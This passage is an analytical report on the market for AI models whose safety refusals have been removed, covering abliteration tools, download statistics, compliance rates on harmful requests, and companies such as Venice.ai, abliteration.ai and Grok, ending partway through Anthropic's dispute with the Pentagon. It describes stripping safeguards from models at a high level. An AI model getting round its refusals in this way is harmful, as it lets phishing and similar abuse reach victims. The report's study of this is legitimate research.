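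Most of these models do what their makers claim. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Only some of the 20 were versions of the 5, so part of the difference could come from the choice of models. But Lin and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared altered models with their source models. Models retrained to remove refusals answered 78% of harmful prompts, against 21% for their source models.

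Supply rose sharply when Weidmann's tool appeared. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The tool accounted for a little over half of the later total. The rest, about 155 a month, is still well above 89 and suggests that output from other methods grew too, though some of these models may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

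Weidmann's figure of 3,500 is hard to reconcile with this unless it includes copies. If his tool made 54% of the roughly 1,520 originals from those months, it had made about 820 by early March. That total would have had to more than quadruple by late May for originals alone to reach 3,500.

### Why supply is weak evidence of demand

The number of uncensored models is a weaker guide to demand than output is in most markets, where producers who keep making things nobody wants run out of money. Uncensored models take little time or money to make and publish. The Financial Times used Weidmann's tool to remove the restrictions from a version of Meta's Llama in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and publishing the result on Hugging Face is free. Weidmann said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, too soon for many people to have found out whether its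 refusals bothered them.

A maker might publish a model to learn the technique, to win followers or to make a political point. Weidmann told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. People with a political motive would keep publishing even if almost nobody downloaded their models. Requests to the largest repackager are better evidence of demand than publication is, because each comes from someone who wanted a particular model enough to ask for it. Some of the requests, however, are for ordinary models.

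The timing also suggests that supply and use can change independently. New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before the tool appeared, so the surge in new models can't have started it. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to Ollama becoming easier to build on. General growth in AI software may also have contributed, but 10a Labs gives no count of all new AI applications on GitHub for comparison.

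Copies inflate the supply further. They make up about two-thirds of 10a Labs' repositories and three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' models. Sokhansanj estimated that compressed versions were 47.5% of the repositories he could classify but drew only 10.1% of the downloads. That download share is probably too low, because he relied on labels and treated unlabeled repositories as uncompressed. In his own data, 21.5% of all downloads went to a single account, the one that tops 10a Labs' list of repackagers.

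Other models are repackaged too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download history, describes intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The ratio of 2.4 copies per original might therefore be normal for a reasonably popular model, but no one has published the same ratio for models that still refuse requests.

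### From downloads to people

A download at least means that a person or program fetched the file, but Hugging Face's public figures don't identify users. A person who runs a model on a newly rented machine every morning may download it 30 times a month, while a company that serves 10,000 customers from one download adds 1 to the count.

Much of the 179 million total also comes from models that nobody uncensored. The most downloaded entry on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without training it to refuse requests. It meets their definition because it has no safeguards, but many people who downloaded it presumably wanted a starting point for their own projects. Two official chat models from the same company come next. Four models from the research group EleutherAI, published before ChatGPT, are also in the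 top ten.

These seven models account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Without them, the average falls from 15,461 to about 9,200, which is still unrepresentative of most of the models. Only 7.9% of the listed models had more than 10,000 downloads, so at least 92% were below the published average. The early models' figures may not reflect people's choices at all, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that outdated software still downloads models from before 2023 automatically, often without using them.

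The same study counted 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million would be about 2% of that, and Lin and colleagues' total would be about 8%, or 5% without the seven models. These percentages are too high because the study counted at most one download per user, model and day, while the totals for uncensored models include every repeat. But the 2.2 billion also includes image generators, search tools and many other kinds of model, so the uncensored models' share of text model downloads alone would be higher. Nobody has measured the size of either error.

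A comparison within Sokhansanj's own data avoids both problems. The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, though he had no figures for about a tenth of them. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million, counted the same way. He also found one uncensored model among 529 on the model marketplace OpenRouter. This suggests that few businesses were paying for uncensored models there in October 2025, but it is weak evidence about private use, since most uncensored models run on people's own computers.

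The second prediction, that the share is rising, remains unsettled. If the 43.1 million downloads Sokhansanj reported built up mostly between spring 2023, when the supply began to grow, and September 2025, they averaged about 1.5 million a month. The 13 million Weidmann reported over roughly six months would be about 2.2 million a month from one tool's output. He has an interest in reporting a large number, and no one has checked it independently, but if it is even roughly right, downloads of uncensored models have sped up. It is unknown whether they have grown faster than downloads of other models, because the platform-wide study ends before his tool appeared.

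### Whether the same models stay in use

People who make uncensored models switch quickly to new base models. Sokhansanj found waves of new uncensored models after major open-weight releases, beginning with Llama 2 in July 2023, and a slowdown in 2025 when fewer notable models came out. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen made up 16.6% of the supply before March 2025 and 32.1% afterwards. If users switched as quickly, each model would be used only briefly, and all-time download counts would mostly reflect models that people had stopped using.

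Applications seem to switch models more slowly. Lin and colleagues looked for websites that offered uncensored chat and identified the models behind 65 of them, usually by watching network traffic or reading the settings pages. Of these, 52 used uncensored open-weight models. The most common was MythoMax-L2-13b, which 18 of them offered. It dates from 2023 and derives from Llama 2, so by mid-2025 several newer generations were available for free. Dolphin's 30% share of GitHub applications also suggests that developers stick with a familiar model, though unused code counts toward that share as much as code in daily use.

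A platform may keep an old model because its users like the way the characters talk, or because it works. Either way, some of the demand survives the arrival of better models. If users do switch from one uncensored model to the next, the niche can last even though no single model does. Hugging Face publishes downloads for the past month and for all time, and comparing the two is a crude test of whether a model is still being downloaded. A model with 240,000 downloads over two years has averaged 10,000 a month. If it had 9,000 last month, people (or their software) are still downloading it, whereas 200 would suggest that most have stopped. None of the three studies reports this comparison.

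The websites also show people using restricted and uncensored models side by side, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. About 71% of the 52 websites also offered censored or closed models. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users on its discussion server, ran Dolphin models under its own names and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The more expensive subscriptions added more powerful models, including GPT-4o. Customers who came for unrestricted models were apparently still willing to pay extra for capability, even from a company that restricts its models. Lin and colleagues could confirm only 183 paying accounts, which they treat as a minimum. They also found that 32 of 16,106 listings from three underground forums, where criminal services advertise, mentioned uncensored models.

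The evidence that uncensored models remain available is much stronger than the evidence that people use them. Hugging Face generally acts against an uncensored model only after a user reports it, and by then other accounts may have copied it. One of the three biggest repackagers lost its profile and all its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the account's 936 copies are still available elsewhere, but doesn't say how many it traced. Lin and colleagues provide firmer evidence, having found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other hosting sites. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms take down altered models.

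This supply is vulnerable because so much of the copying depends on three accounts. Removing them would slow the spread of new models and might make those models harder for beginners to run, but it would do little about files people already have on their own disks. Someone who wants to leave a restricted model will therefore probably always have an alternative. That keeps the effort of switching fairly low but doesn't make anyone want to switch.

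### What a model loses along with its refusals

Removing a model's refusals does little damage to its performance on standard tests. If the damage were large, users would have to accept worse answers in exchange for fewer restrictions, which would give restricted models an advantage. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after removal on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects.

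| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 66.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 70.1% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | 65.2% | +0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | 71.3% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | 76.2% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 72.6% | −2.1 |

The average change is a loss of 0.1 points, and four of the six models improved slightly, probably by chance. But researchers made these alterations carefully, and a hobbyist's version could be worse. The exam also asks only for single-letter answers, so a damaged model could still do well on it. Sokhansanj examined altered models that people had published and found that 3.2% of their responses were errors or nonsense, against none from the unaltered models. He concludes that users needn't give up capability to remove refusals. His test supports that only in part, because it measured whether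 the models complied and produced readable text, not how good the answers were.

Removing refusals can also make a model much more willing to answer without making it much more skilled. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Someone who switches models because of refusals gets answers to the blocked requests, but the underlying model's ability still limits the quality of those answers.

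Developers could try to make removal harder by making refusals more difficult to separate from everything else the model does. Young's experiments show no steady progress toward this. He applied several removal methods to five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer model. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer model's refusal rate after removal ranged from 26 percentage points below the older model's to 37 points above it.

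So most of the capability gap comes from the model people start with, and removing refusals adds very little to it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the uncensored versions are mostly small even by open-weight standards. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of 10a Labs' entries, because that size runs on consumer hardware. The largest open-weight models need far more expensive machines, so a typical hobbyist gives up more capability than someone running the best available uncensored model.

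Small faults could also do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot user who gets nonsense can ask again, but an agent may already have acted on it. If 3.2% of an altered model's responses were broken and the faults were independent, a 20-step task would hit at least one fault 48% of the time (1 − 0.968^20). The real fault rate in ordinary work may be much lower, since Sokhansanj's figure comes from unsafe requests and some of his models were old or crude blends.

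## Companies that sell fewer restrictions

The third prediction was that buyers would pay for fewer restrictions, which is a stricter test than whether they would download a free model. Several companies now sell models that refuse less than the mainstream ones, and some have disclosed how many customers they have. But each also offers something else, such as privacy, a low price or availability inside a popular app, and customers pay a single price for the whole package.

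For scale, OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025* (Sherwood News, 2026). It had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026).

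### Venice.ai

Venice.ai comes closest to selling an ordinary chatbot with fewer limits. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded it in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports more than 3.5 million registered users on 1 July 2026, up from 3 million in April, according to GeekWire. Venice says it became profitable in the first quarter of 2026, and The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* reports annualised revenue of over $70 million. The user numbers come from a company announcing a funding round, and a registered user may have tried the service only once, so probably well under 3.5 million people use it each week.

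Venice sells both restricted and uncensored models. 10a Labs found GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini in Venice's catalogue, along with Venice Uncensored, at $0.20 per million input tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and Venice Role Play Uncensored, at $0.50. Venice claims that the Dolphin model it commissioned refuses only 2.2% of the time. The limits a customer meets depend mostly on the model she picks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep the refusals they were trained to make when Venice resells them, and Venice says it also keeps some safeguards against illegal activity.

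The free version allows ten text prompts a day. A Pro subscription removes that limit and costs $18 a month or $149 a year, according to MEXC's *Apa Itu Venice AI?*, an Indonesian guide from January 2026. If all of the $70 million came from Pro subscriptions at those prices, Venice would have between 320,000 and 470,000 Pro subscribers. The real number is probably lower, because Venice also charges developers for access.

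Very little of the revenue can come from developers buying uncensored text by the token. Venice says it processes 1.3 trillion tokens a month. If all of them were input, they would bring in $3.1 million a year at $0.20 per million tokens, or $7.8 million at $0.50. Output usually costs more than input, but there is much less of it. So most of the money must come from subscriptions or from more expensive models, including the restricted ones. Some of the traffic may bring in no payment per token, since developers can instead reserve computing capacity by locking up Venice's cryptocurrency, VVV.

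Venice's founders also put privacy ahead of the lack of restrictions when they describe the product. The company says it keeps no record of prompts and stores conversations on the user's device. Proudman told GeekWire that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and relationships, and that a breach or a subpoena could expose those conversations. Someone asking such questions may want privacy without objecting to refusals. Someone with an embarrassing request may well want both privacy and fewer refusals, and that customer's two reasons for choosing Venice are hard to separate even in principle.

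### Whether a price above cost shows payment for missing restrictions

It is tempting to reason that if a company charges more for an uncensored model than it costs to run, its buyers must be paying for the missing restrictions. The price of a hosted model can be written as

P = c + m + r

where c is the cost of serving the model, m is what a seller can charge on top for any comparable model (for convenience, speed, privacy or a familiar brand), and r is the extra that buyers pay because the model refuses less. A price above cost shows that m + r is positive. It does not show that r is.

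In a hypothetical example, a host spends $0.12 to serve a million tokens from either the ordinary or the uncensored version of a model, and charges $0.20. The uncensored version sells for two-thirds more than it costs, but r is zero because the ordinary version earns the same margin.

Low prices for uncensored models also don't show that buyers care little about restrictions. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes and the tools are free, so any host that charged a large premium would soon have rivals offering the same thing for less. This competition would push r towards zero even if some customers would have paid ten times the price.

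Venice does not appear to charge a premium. On OpenRouter in 2025, customers paid an average of about $0.15 per million tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and $0.39 for a popular DeepSeek model. These averages are not strictly comparable with Venice's input prices because they also cover output and include discounts for repeated text. Venice charges more for its role-play model than for its general uncensored one, which could mean that role-players will pay more or that the model costs more to run. Its $18 subscription is also cheaper than SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok, for which xAI charges roughly $30 a month, according to Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances.

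Two other comparisons would be much more informative. One is between the prices a single host charges for the same base model with and without its refusals. The other is between how much paying Venice Pro customers use uncensored and moderated models. They can choose among models with different levels of moderation, so the share of their requests that goes to uncensored models would show how often they prefer them when both are readily available. The figure of 1.3 trillion tokens combines usage of both kinds.

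### Businesses that want to write the rules themselves

Abliteration.ai sells to companies. It is named after abliteration, a technique that removes a model's refusals by suppressing the pattern of internal activity that produces them. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as security testers, trust and safety teams (who moderate online platforms), machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. Security testers need working attack code to test whether a client's system can withstand it. Moderation teams need thousands of examples of abuse to train a filter, and a mainstream model may decline to write them.

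The company plainly expects customers who have been refused elsewhere, since the search terms in the page's code include "claude refused prompt alternative". It has also made switching easy. A developer whose software already uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface only has to change the web address to which it sends requests. In the switching condition, k is therefore close to zero for these buyers, although g may not be. The strongest model the company offers is an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, so a business does not have to use the small models that hobbyists run at home.

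Under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned.", abliteration.ai advertises restrictions that buyers set themselves. Alongside its model, the company sells a filter that allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request according to the customer's written rules, and logs the reasons. In the sample log on its home page, the filter approves attack code for an authorised security team, removes personal details from a patient's record, and refuses to help someone harass a colleague.

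This demand differs from the kind the selection argument needs. A bank that buys such a service may end up with a system stricter than ChatGPT on most subjects and looser on one or two, but the bank decides the rules instead of the developer. That could still matter for other people if a less scrupulous buyer wrote the rules, because such an arrangement doesn't require the customer to include the rule about harassment. The company's home page is evidence of what it hopes to sell, not of how many businesses have bought it.

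### Grok and Nous Research

Grok is by far the biggest product with a reputation for fewer limits. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, it is positioned as the "free speech" alternative to ChatGPT. xAI still keeps some legal and safety limits on it. Fortune (2026) reports that about 117 million people used Grok each month in the first half of 2026, and 1.9 million of them paid for a SuperGrok plan. Sacra estimates that xAI's AI business, excluding the social network X, was bringing in about $500 million a year at the end of 2025.

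At least three things besides fewer refusals could explain why so many people use Grok: X puts it in front of its users, much of it is free, and the models are good at some ordinary tasks. The number of users may therefore overstate demand for fewer restrictions.

X had 550 million users in March 2026, according to a Social Media Today report on a filing by SpaceX, which now owns both X and Grok. Grok's monthly audience is about a fifth of that. Of the 6.3 million people who pay for X or Grok, 4.4 million have X Premium, which bundles Grok with other features. Fortune compares the 1.6% of Grok's users who pay with the roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users who paid in 2025, but Grok's share rises to 5.4% if every X Premium subscriber uses Grok and is counted as paying for it. Both percentages give little evidence that paying customers are unusually attached to Grok.

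App data provide some evidence that Grok's use doesn't depend entirely on X. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* finds that Grok gets some users from X but is mostly building its own base, and that its daily use worldwide rose 56% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. People who download a separate app have at least looked for it. The first quarter of 2026 also included the controversy over sexualised images made with Grok, so a looser content policy may have attracted some of them. But Apptopia also finds that many users soon stop using the app, which would be less likely if they had found something there that they badly wanted and couldn't get from ChatGPT.

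The effects of price and quality are clearest where X has no influence. Developers on OpenRouter choose among hundreds of models by name, and for most of 2025 they used xAI's models overwhelmingly for programming, which often made up more than 80% of tokens. Looser restrictions on erotica or politics don't help with programming. Role-play and other subjects gained ground only in late November, around the time xAI began giving a model away through some consumer apps. Among businesses more generally, Fortune cites data from the spending tracker Ramp that put xAI's adoption at 3%.

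Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to a news item carried beside The Information's *OnlyFans’ New Investor Reveals Financials, IPO Ambitions in Rare Interview*. That is more than eight times Grok's monthly audience a few months earlier. Nobody markets Gemini as unrestricted, but Google can promote it through its phones and search engine. So a widely distributed product can build an enormous audience without loose restrictions, and Grok has not shown that loose restrictions are enough on their own. They probably account for a minority of Grok's use, though nobody outside xAI has the data to estimate the share. Conversation logs could settle this by showing how many requests other assistants would have refused.

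Nous Research, which publishes the Hermes models, is much smaller. Lin and colleagues concluded that one of its early models, Nous-Capybara, was probably uncensored, because the developers had removed examples of refusals and ethical caution from its training data. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $50 million, nearly all of it from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm, at a valuation of $1 billion. But Fortune's account centres on the company's plan to use a blockchain in training models, so the valuation is weak evidence of what users will pay to avoid refusals.

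Traffic on OpenRouter is a better guide. Nous Research is not among the top ten developers of open-weight models by tokens processed there between November 2024 and November 2025. Models from DeepSeek, which ranked first, processed 14.37 trillion tokens. Models from Google, which ranked tenth, processed 0.82 trillion, so those from Nous Research must have processed fewer.

### How much role-play passes through OpenRouter

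Those figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It is the best public record of what people use less restricted models for. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, followed by programming at 15% to 20%. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, so their role-play was roughly 17% of the total.

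OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so much of this role-play presumably comes from apps that buy tokens for their own users. The study leaves out conversations in ChatGPT's own app, where hundreds of millions of people ask for help with homework and email, so it overstates the importance of role-play in AI use generally. It also leaves out models that people run at home, and so misses some of the most private role-play.

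The method also has gaps. Aubakirova and colleagues never saw what anyone wrote. OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters. It tagged 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content and nearly 60% as role-playing games. The adult share is probably too low, because stories often turn sexual long after that point and customers who send sexual prompts have more reason than most to decline the discount.

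If the tag is accurate and role-play on open-weight models resembles role-play on the platform as a whole, adult material made up about 8% of open-weight traffic (15.4% of 52%). Most of the other role-play appears to be adventure games and fiction. These stories can still run into restrictions, because a fantasy battle or a murder mystery contains violence, but many of them would probably pass a mainstream model's filters.

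Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players favour open-weight models because those models have fewer content filters. But they didn't measure refusals, and cost could explain much of the pattern. An app may send the earlier part of the story back to the model with every new message, so a long session can use many tokens. In the study, role-play costs less than the category median of $0.73 per million tokens.

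Role-players' choice of models also suggests that they don't need one that never refuses. None of the ten developers with the most open-weight traffic specialises in uncensored models. DeepSeek leads the list, and role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of its use. Sokhansanj also found hardly any uncensored models on OpenRouter. Cheap, fairly permissive models from large developers seem to satisfy most of this demand.

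Restricted models lost share in role-play. Proprietary models fell from about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 to 42% by late autumn, while open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. The second prediction described this sort of shift, and it happened in the category where refusals are most likely to be a nuisance. Still, proprietary models kept that 42% even though cheaper, less restricted models were available alongside them.

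Open-weight models have since grown well beyond a third of OpenRouter's traffic. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a newer snapshot in which they account for 69.1% of tokens. This growth doesn't necessarily reflect demand for fewer restrictions. Most developers of open-weight models train them to refuse some requests before releasing them, and the snapshot doesn't divide the traffic by use, so programmers looking for lower prices could account for the whole increase.

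### Large in tokens, small in money

The role-play traffic represents little money. The ten leading open-weight developers handled 33.8 trillion tokens over the thirteen months of the OpenRouter study. If 52% were role-play, that is about 17.6 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $7 million at $0.39 per million, the price of the popular DeepSeek model. The true figure could be double or half that, since prices varied and the role-play share covers only the later months, but it is tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue.

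Developers of the underlying models therefore have little to gain from competing for role-play on OpenRouter. Programming is more lucrative, and a developer can do well while turning away much of the role-play market. Anthropic took more than 60% of programming spending for most of the period. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of its Claude models, and role-play made up very little.

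Apps that sell role-play to the public can charge far more than the tokens cost them, but few publish their finances, so their revenue is uncertain. Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service described earlier, would earn about $3.4 million a year if all 14,000 of its active users took the cheapest subscription, at $19.99 a month. It would earn about $44,000 if the only subscribers were the 183 paying accounts that Lin and colleagues could confirm.

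A larger figure comes from Fanvue, a website where subscribers pay individual creators for adult material. *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that Fanvue's annual recurring revenue reached $100 million in 2025, up from $40 million the year before. Fanvue allows creators who are entirely computer-generated. Its competitor Fansly banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025, which left Fanvue as the only major site of its kind that allowed it, so the looser policy may have won Fanvue business. But Fanvue also has human creators, and its customers are buying pictures and attention from a persona, which may not involve a chatbot. Its growth is evidence that people will pay for sexual material made with AI, but only indirect evidence that they will pay for a model that refuses less.

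| Service | Users | Share of ChatGPT's weekly users | Yearly revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 117 million a month (first half of 2026) | Under 10% | About $500 million (end of 2025) | Under 2.5% (2025) |
| Fanvue | Not given | Not given | About $100 million (2025) | Under 0.5% (2025) |
| Venice.ai | 3.5 million registered (July 2026) | 0.3% | Over $70 million (July 2026) | About 0.2% (August 2026) |
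| Muah.AI | 14,000 active (2025) | 0.001% | $44,000 to $3.4 million | Under 0.02% (2025) |

The user shares overstate the smaller services' relative size, because they compare monthly or registered users with ChatGPT's weekly users. All four services together earn less than $700 million a year, about 3% of what OpenAI alone was earning at the end of 2025. The amount customers pay for fewer restrictions must be far smaller, since most of that revenue is Grok's. But the table omits many companion apps that publish no figures. Character.AI, one of the best known, tightened its rules under outside pressure, and how its users responded is better evidence than a revenue estimate.

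### What people pay for

Fiction and role-play, some of it sexual, account for most of the measurable volume. The main uses abliteration.ai names are security testing and producing training data, and its customers may be few but could spend heavily. Venice sells to a broader public, and many of its customers may care as much about privacy as about the missing filters.

Nearly all of this demand concerns content restrictions. Security work comes closest to an exception, because code written to break into a client's system with permission can also be used to break into other systems without it. Venice's founder hopes to serve "several billion AI agents", and abliteration.ai invites customers to build agents on its model, but neither company advertises an agent that will deceive a supplier or hide what it has done. A buyer could presumably build such an agent with their products. So far, the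 sellers seem to find it more profitable to offer private conversations or uninterrupted stories.

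## What followed when providers tightened, loosened or defended their restrictions

Comparing Grok with ChatGPT, or Venice with either, confuses the effect of restrictions with those of price, quality and distribution. A change at a single provider is a better test because we can compare the product with its own past. The fourth prediction was that providers that tightened restrictions would permanently lose users. To check this, we need user figures from months after the change, ideally retention figures, which show how many earlier users remain. Providers rarely publish these, and they tend to change several things at once.

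### Character.AI and other companion apps

Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, tightened its rules under legal pressure from five parents who had sued it over harm to their children. Two of the cases concerned suicides. According to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then.

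Those teenagers didn't choose to leave, so the ban can't test the prediction. Adults' behaviour is more informative. In 2026 Character.AI added content filters and age checks that affected them too, and many were furious. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of hostile posts on Reddit, including some from people who said they were quitting, and five forums for resisting the changes or finding alternatives.

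The filters were only one of their complaints. Character.AI had also put many more advertisements in the app, cut back free use and replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. The company's feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all negative, and the most popular one criticized its overdramatic style. IBTimes Australia's *Is Character.AI Down Today?* (2026) describes repeated outages in April and reports that some users moved to a rival called Chai, though the core users mostly stayed loyal.

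The company said in March 2026 that it had almost 20 million monthly users, according to ABC Color's *Character.AI* (2026). By October it had about 12 million active users, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. If both figures count the same thing, the app lost about 40% of its users in seven months. The ban on under-18s had taken full effect before March, so it can explain the fall only if later age checks caught teenagers who had been posing as adults. Neither figure measures retention, since the 12 million could include many newcomers.

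Revenue, by contrast, rose during 2026 and reached about $5.3 million in August, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026), which draws on court filings. Advertising, which began in mid-2025, and in-app purchases, which began in early 2026, probably explain much of the rise. The company may have lost users because of the tightening, but the tightening didn't stop it from earning more.

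Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its accounts suggest that the problem was computing costs more than restrictions. From January to August the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. That is 58 cents a month for each of its 12 million users, while August's revenue was 44 cents per user. The company was losing money on its average user, and some of the changes people hated most, such as usage limits and simpler models, were ways to spend less on them.

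The chief executive also blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Kentucky had sued over chatbots that allegedly led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania over one that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The company's legal trouble therefore came from having had too few restrictions.

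Users' anger at a companion app is also weak evidence that content restrictions caused it. In November 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose general chatbot many people use for romantic role-play, limited the length of conversations. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* reports that the app's rating in one Chinese app store fell to 2.6 stars out of five, and that one reviewer wrote "Give me back my husband" five times in a row. DeepSeek had imposed the limits to reduce the load on its servers, and they applied to all conversations. One heavy user responded by switching between the free app, DeepSeek's paid service and rival chatbots. Users seem to be upset by losing a familiar character, whether the cause is a filter or a shortage of computing power.

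In an older case, users got a restriction partly reversed. In February 2023 Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play, shortly after Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users described the change as a bereavement. In late March Luka restored the feature, but only for users who had joined before 1 February. It evidently thought its existing customers were worth placating. Without public figures for cancellations and returns, though, there is no way to tell whether many had left or Luka only feared that they would.

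### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI planned to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica but did not follow through. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would let verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT’s ‘Erotic Mode’* gives the original launch date as December 2025, which later slipped to the first quarter of 2026. On 26 March 2026, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the mode still had no launch date on 6 September, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

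ChatGPT's adult mode never launched, so nobody knows how many people would have used it. The case is still useful because OpenAI, unlike outsiders, can see what its users ask for and how often ChatGPT refuses them. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* (2026) says the mode was meant to increase engagement, so OpenAI expected some demand. But staff worried about unhealthy attachments and about minors seeing sexual material, and investors reportedly thought the business would gain little for the risk. OpenAI had also trained its earlier models to avoid sexual conversations, which made it harder to train a model for the new mode.

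The investors' view fits the small sums that role-play brings in on OpenRouter, but it doesn't show that demand for erotica is small in absolute terms. OpenAI is large enough to regard a billion-dollar product as minor and decline to risk its reputation for it. The company's priorities had also changed. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) links the decision to a general move towards business products, and OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week. The company was also facing lawsuits over users' suicides.

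Disappointed users don't seem to have left ChatGPT in large numbers, although a few million could have gone unnoticed in a total of more than a billion. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes a version launched on 18 August that by default gives users aged 13 to 17 stricter limits on violence, self-harm and sexual content. Elgan reads it as proof that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. On that view, OpenAI keeps the adult version looser for commercial reasons, though adults might reasonably want different limits from a 13-year-old.

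### Grok's sexualised images

xAI went ahead where OpenAI held back. Grok already offered a "Spicy" mode and sexual conversation with animated characters. Then, around the start of 2026, users flooded X with images in which Grok had undressed real people, some of them minors.

xAI soon came under pressure from governments. Thubron reports threats of legal action and bans in some regions, which forced the company to make changes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time in January, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. So even if some users wanted this freedom, the company could not go on offering it unchanged.

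It is unclear whether the looser rules won Grok any lasting users. Apptopia measured growth in daily use in the first quarter of 2026, which is consistent with a gain, but that quarter includes weeks before and after xAI's changes, and Grok received enormous publicity during it. Daily figures by country would be much better evidence. In countries that had not blocked Grok, a sharp fall in use when xAI restricted the images would mean that some of the growth had depended on the looser rules. A brief fall followed by recovery would suggest that most users had come for something else.

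### What the Pentagon wanted and Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerns a different kind of restriction, which limits what a powerful customer may do to other people with the company's model. The department objected strongly enough to stop buying, and it had alternatives, so this is the closest thing so far to a test of a conduct restriction.

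Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified systems. The following sequence comes from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

1. Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".
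2. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
3. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept.
4. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
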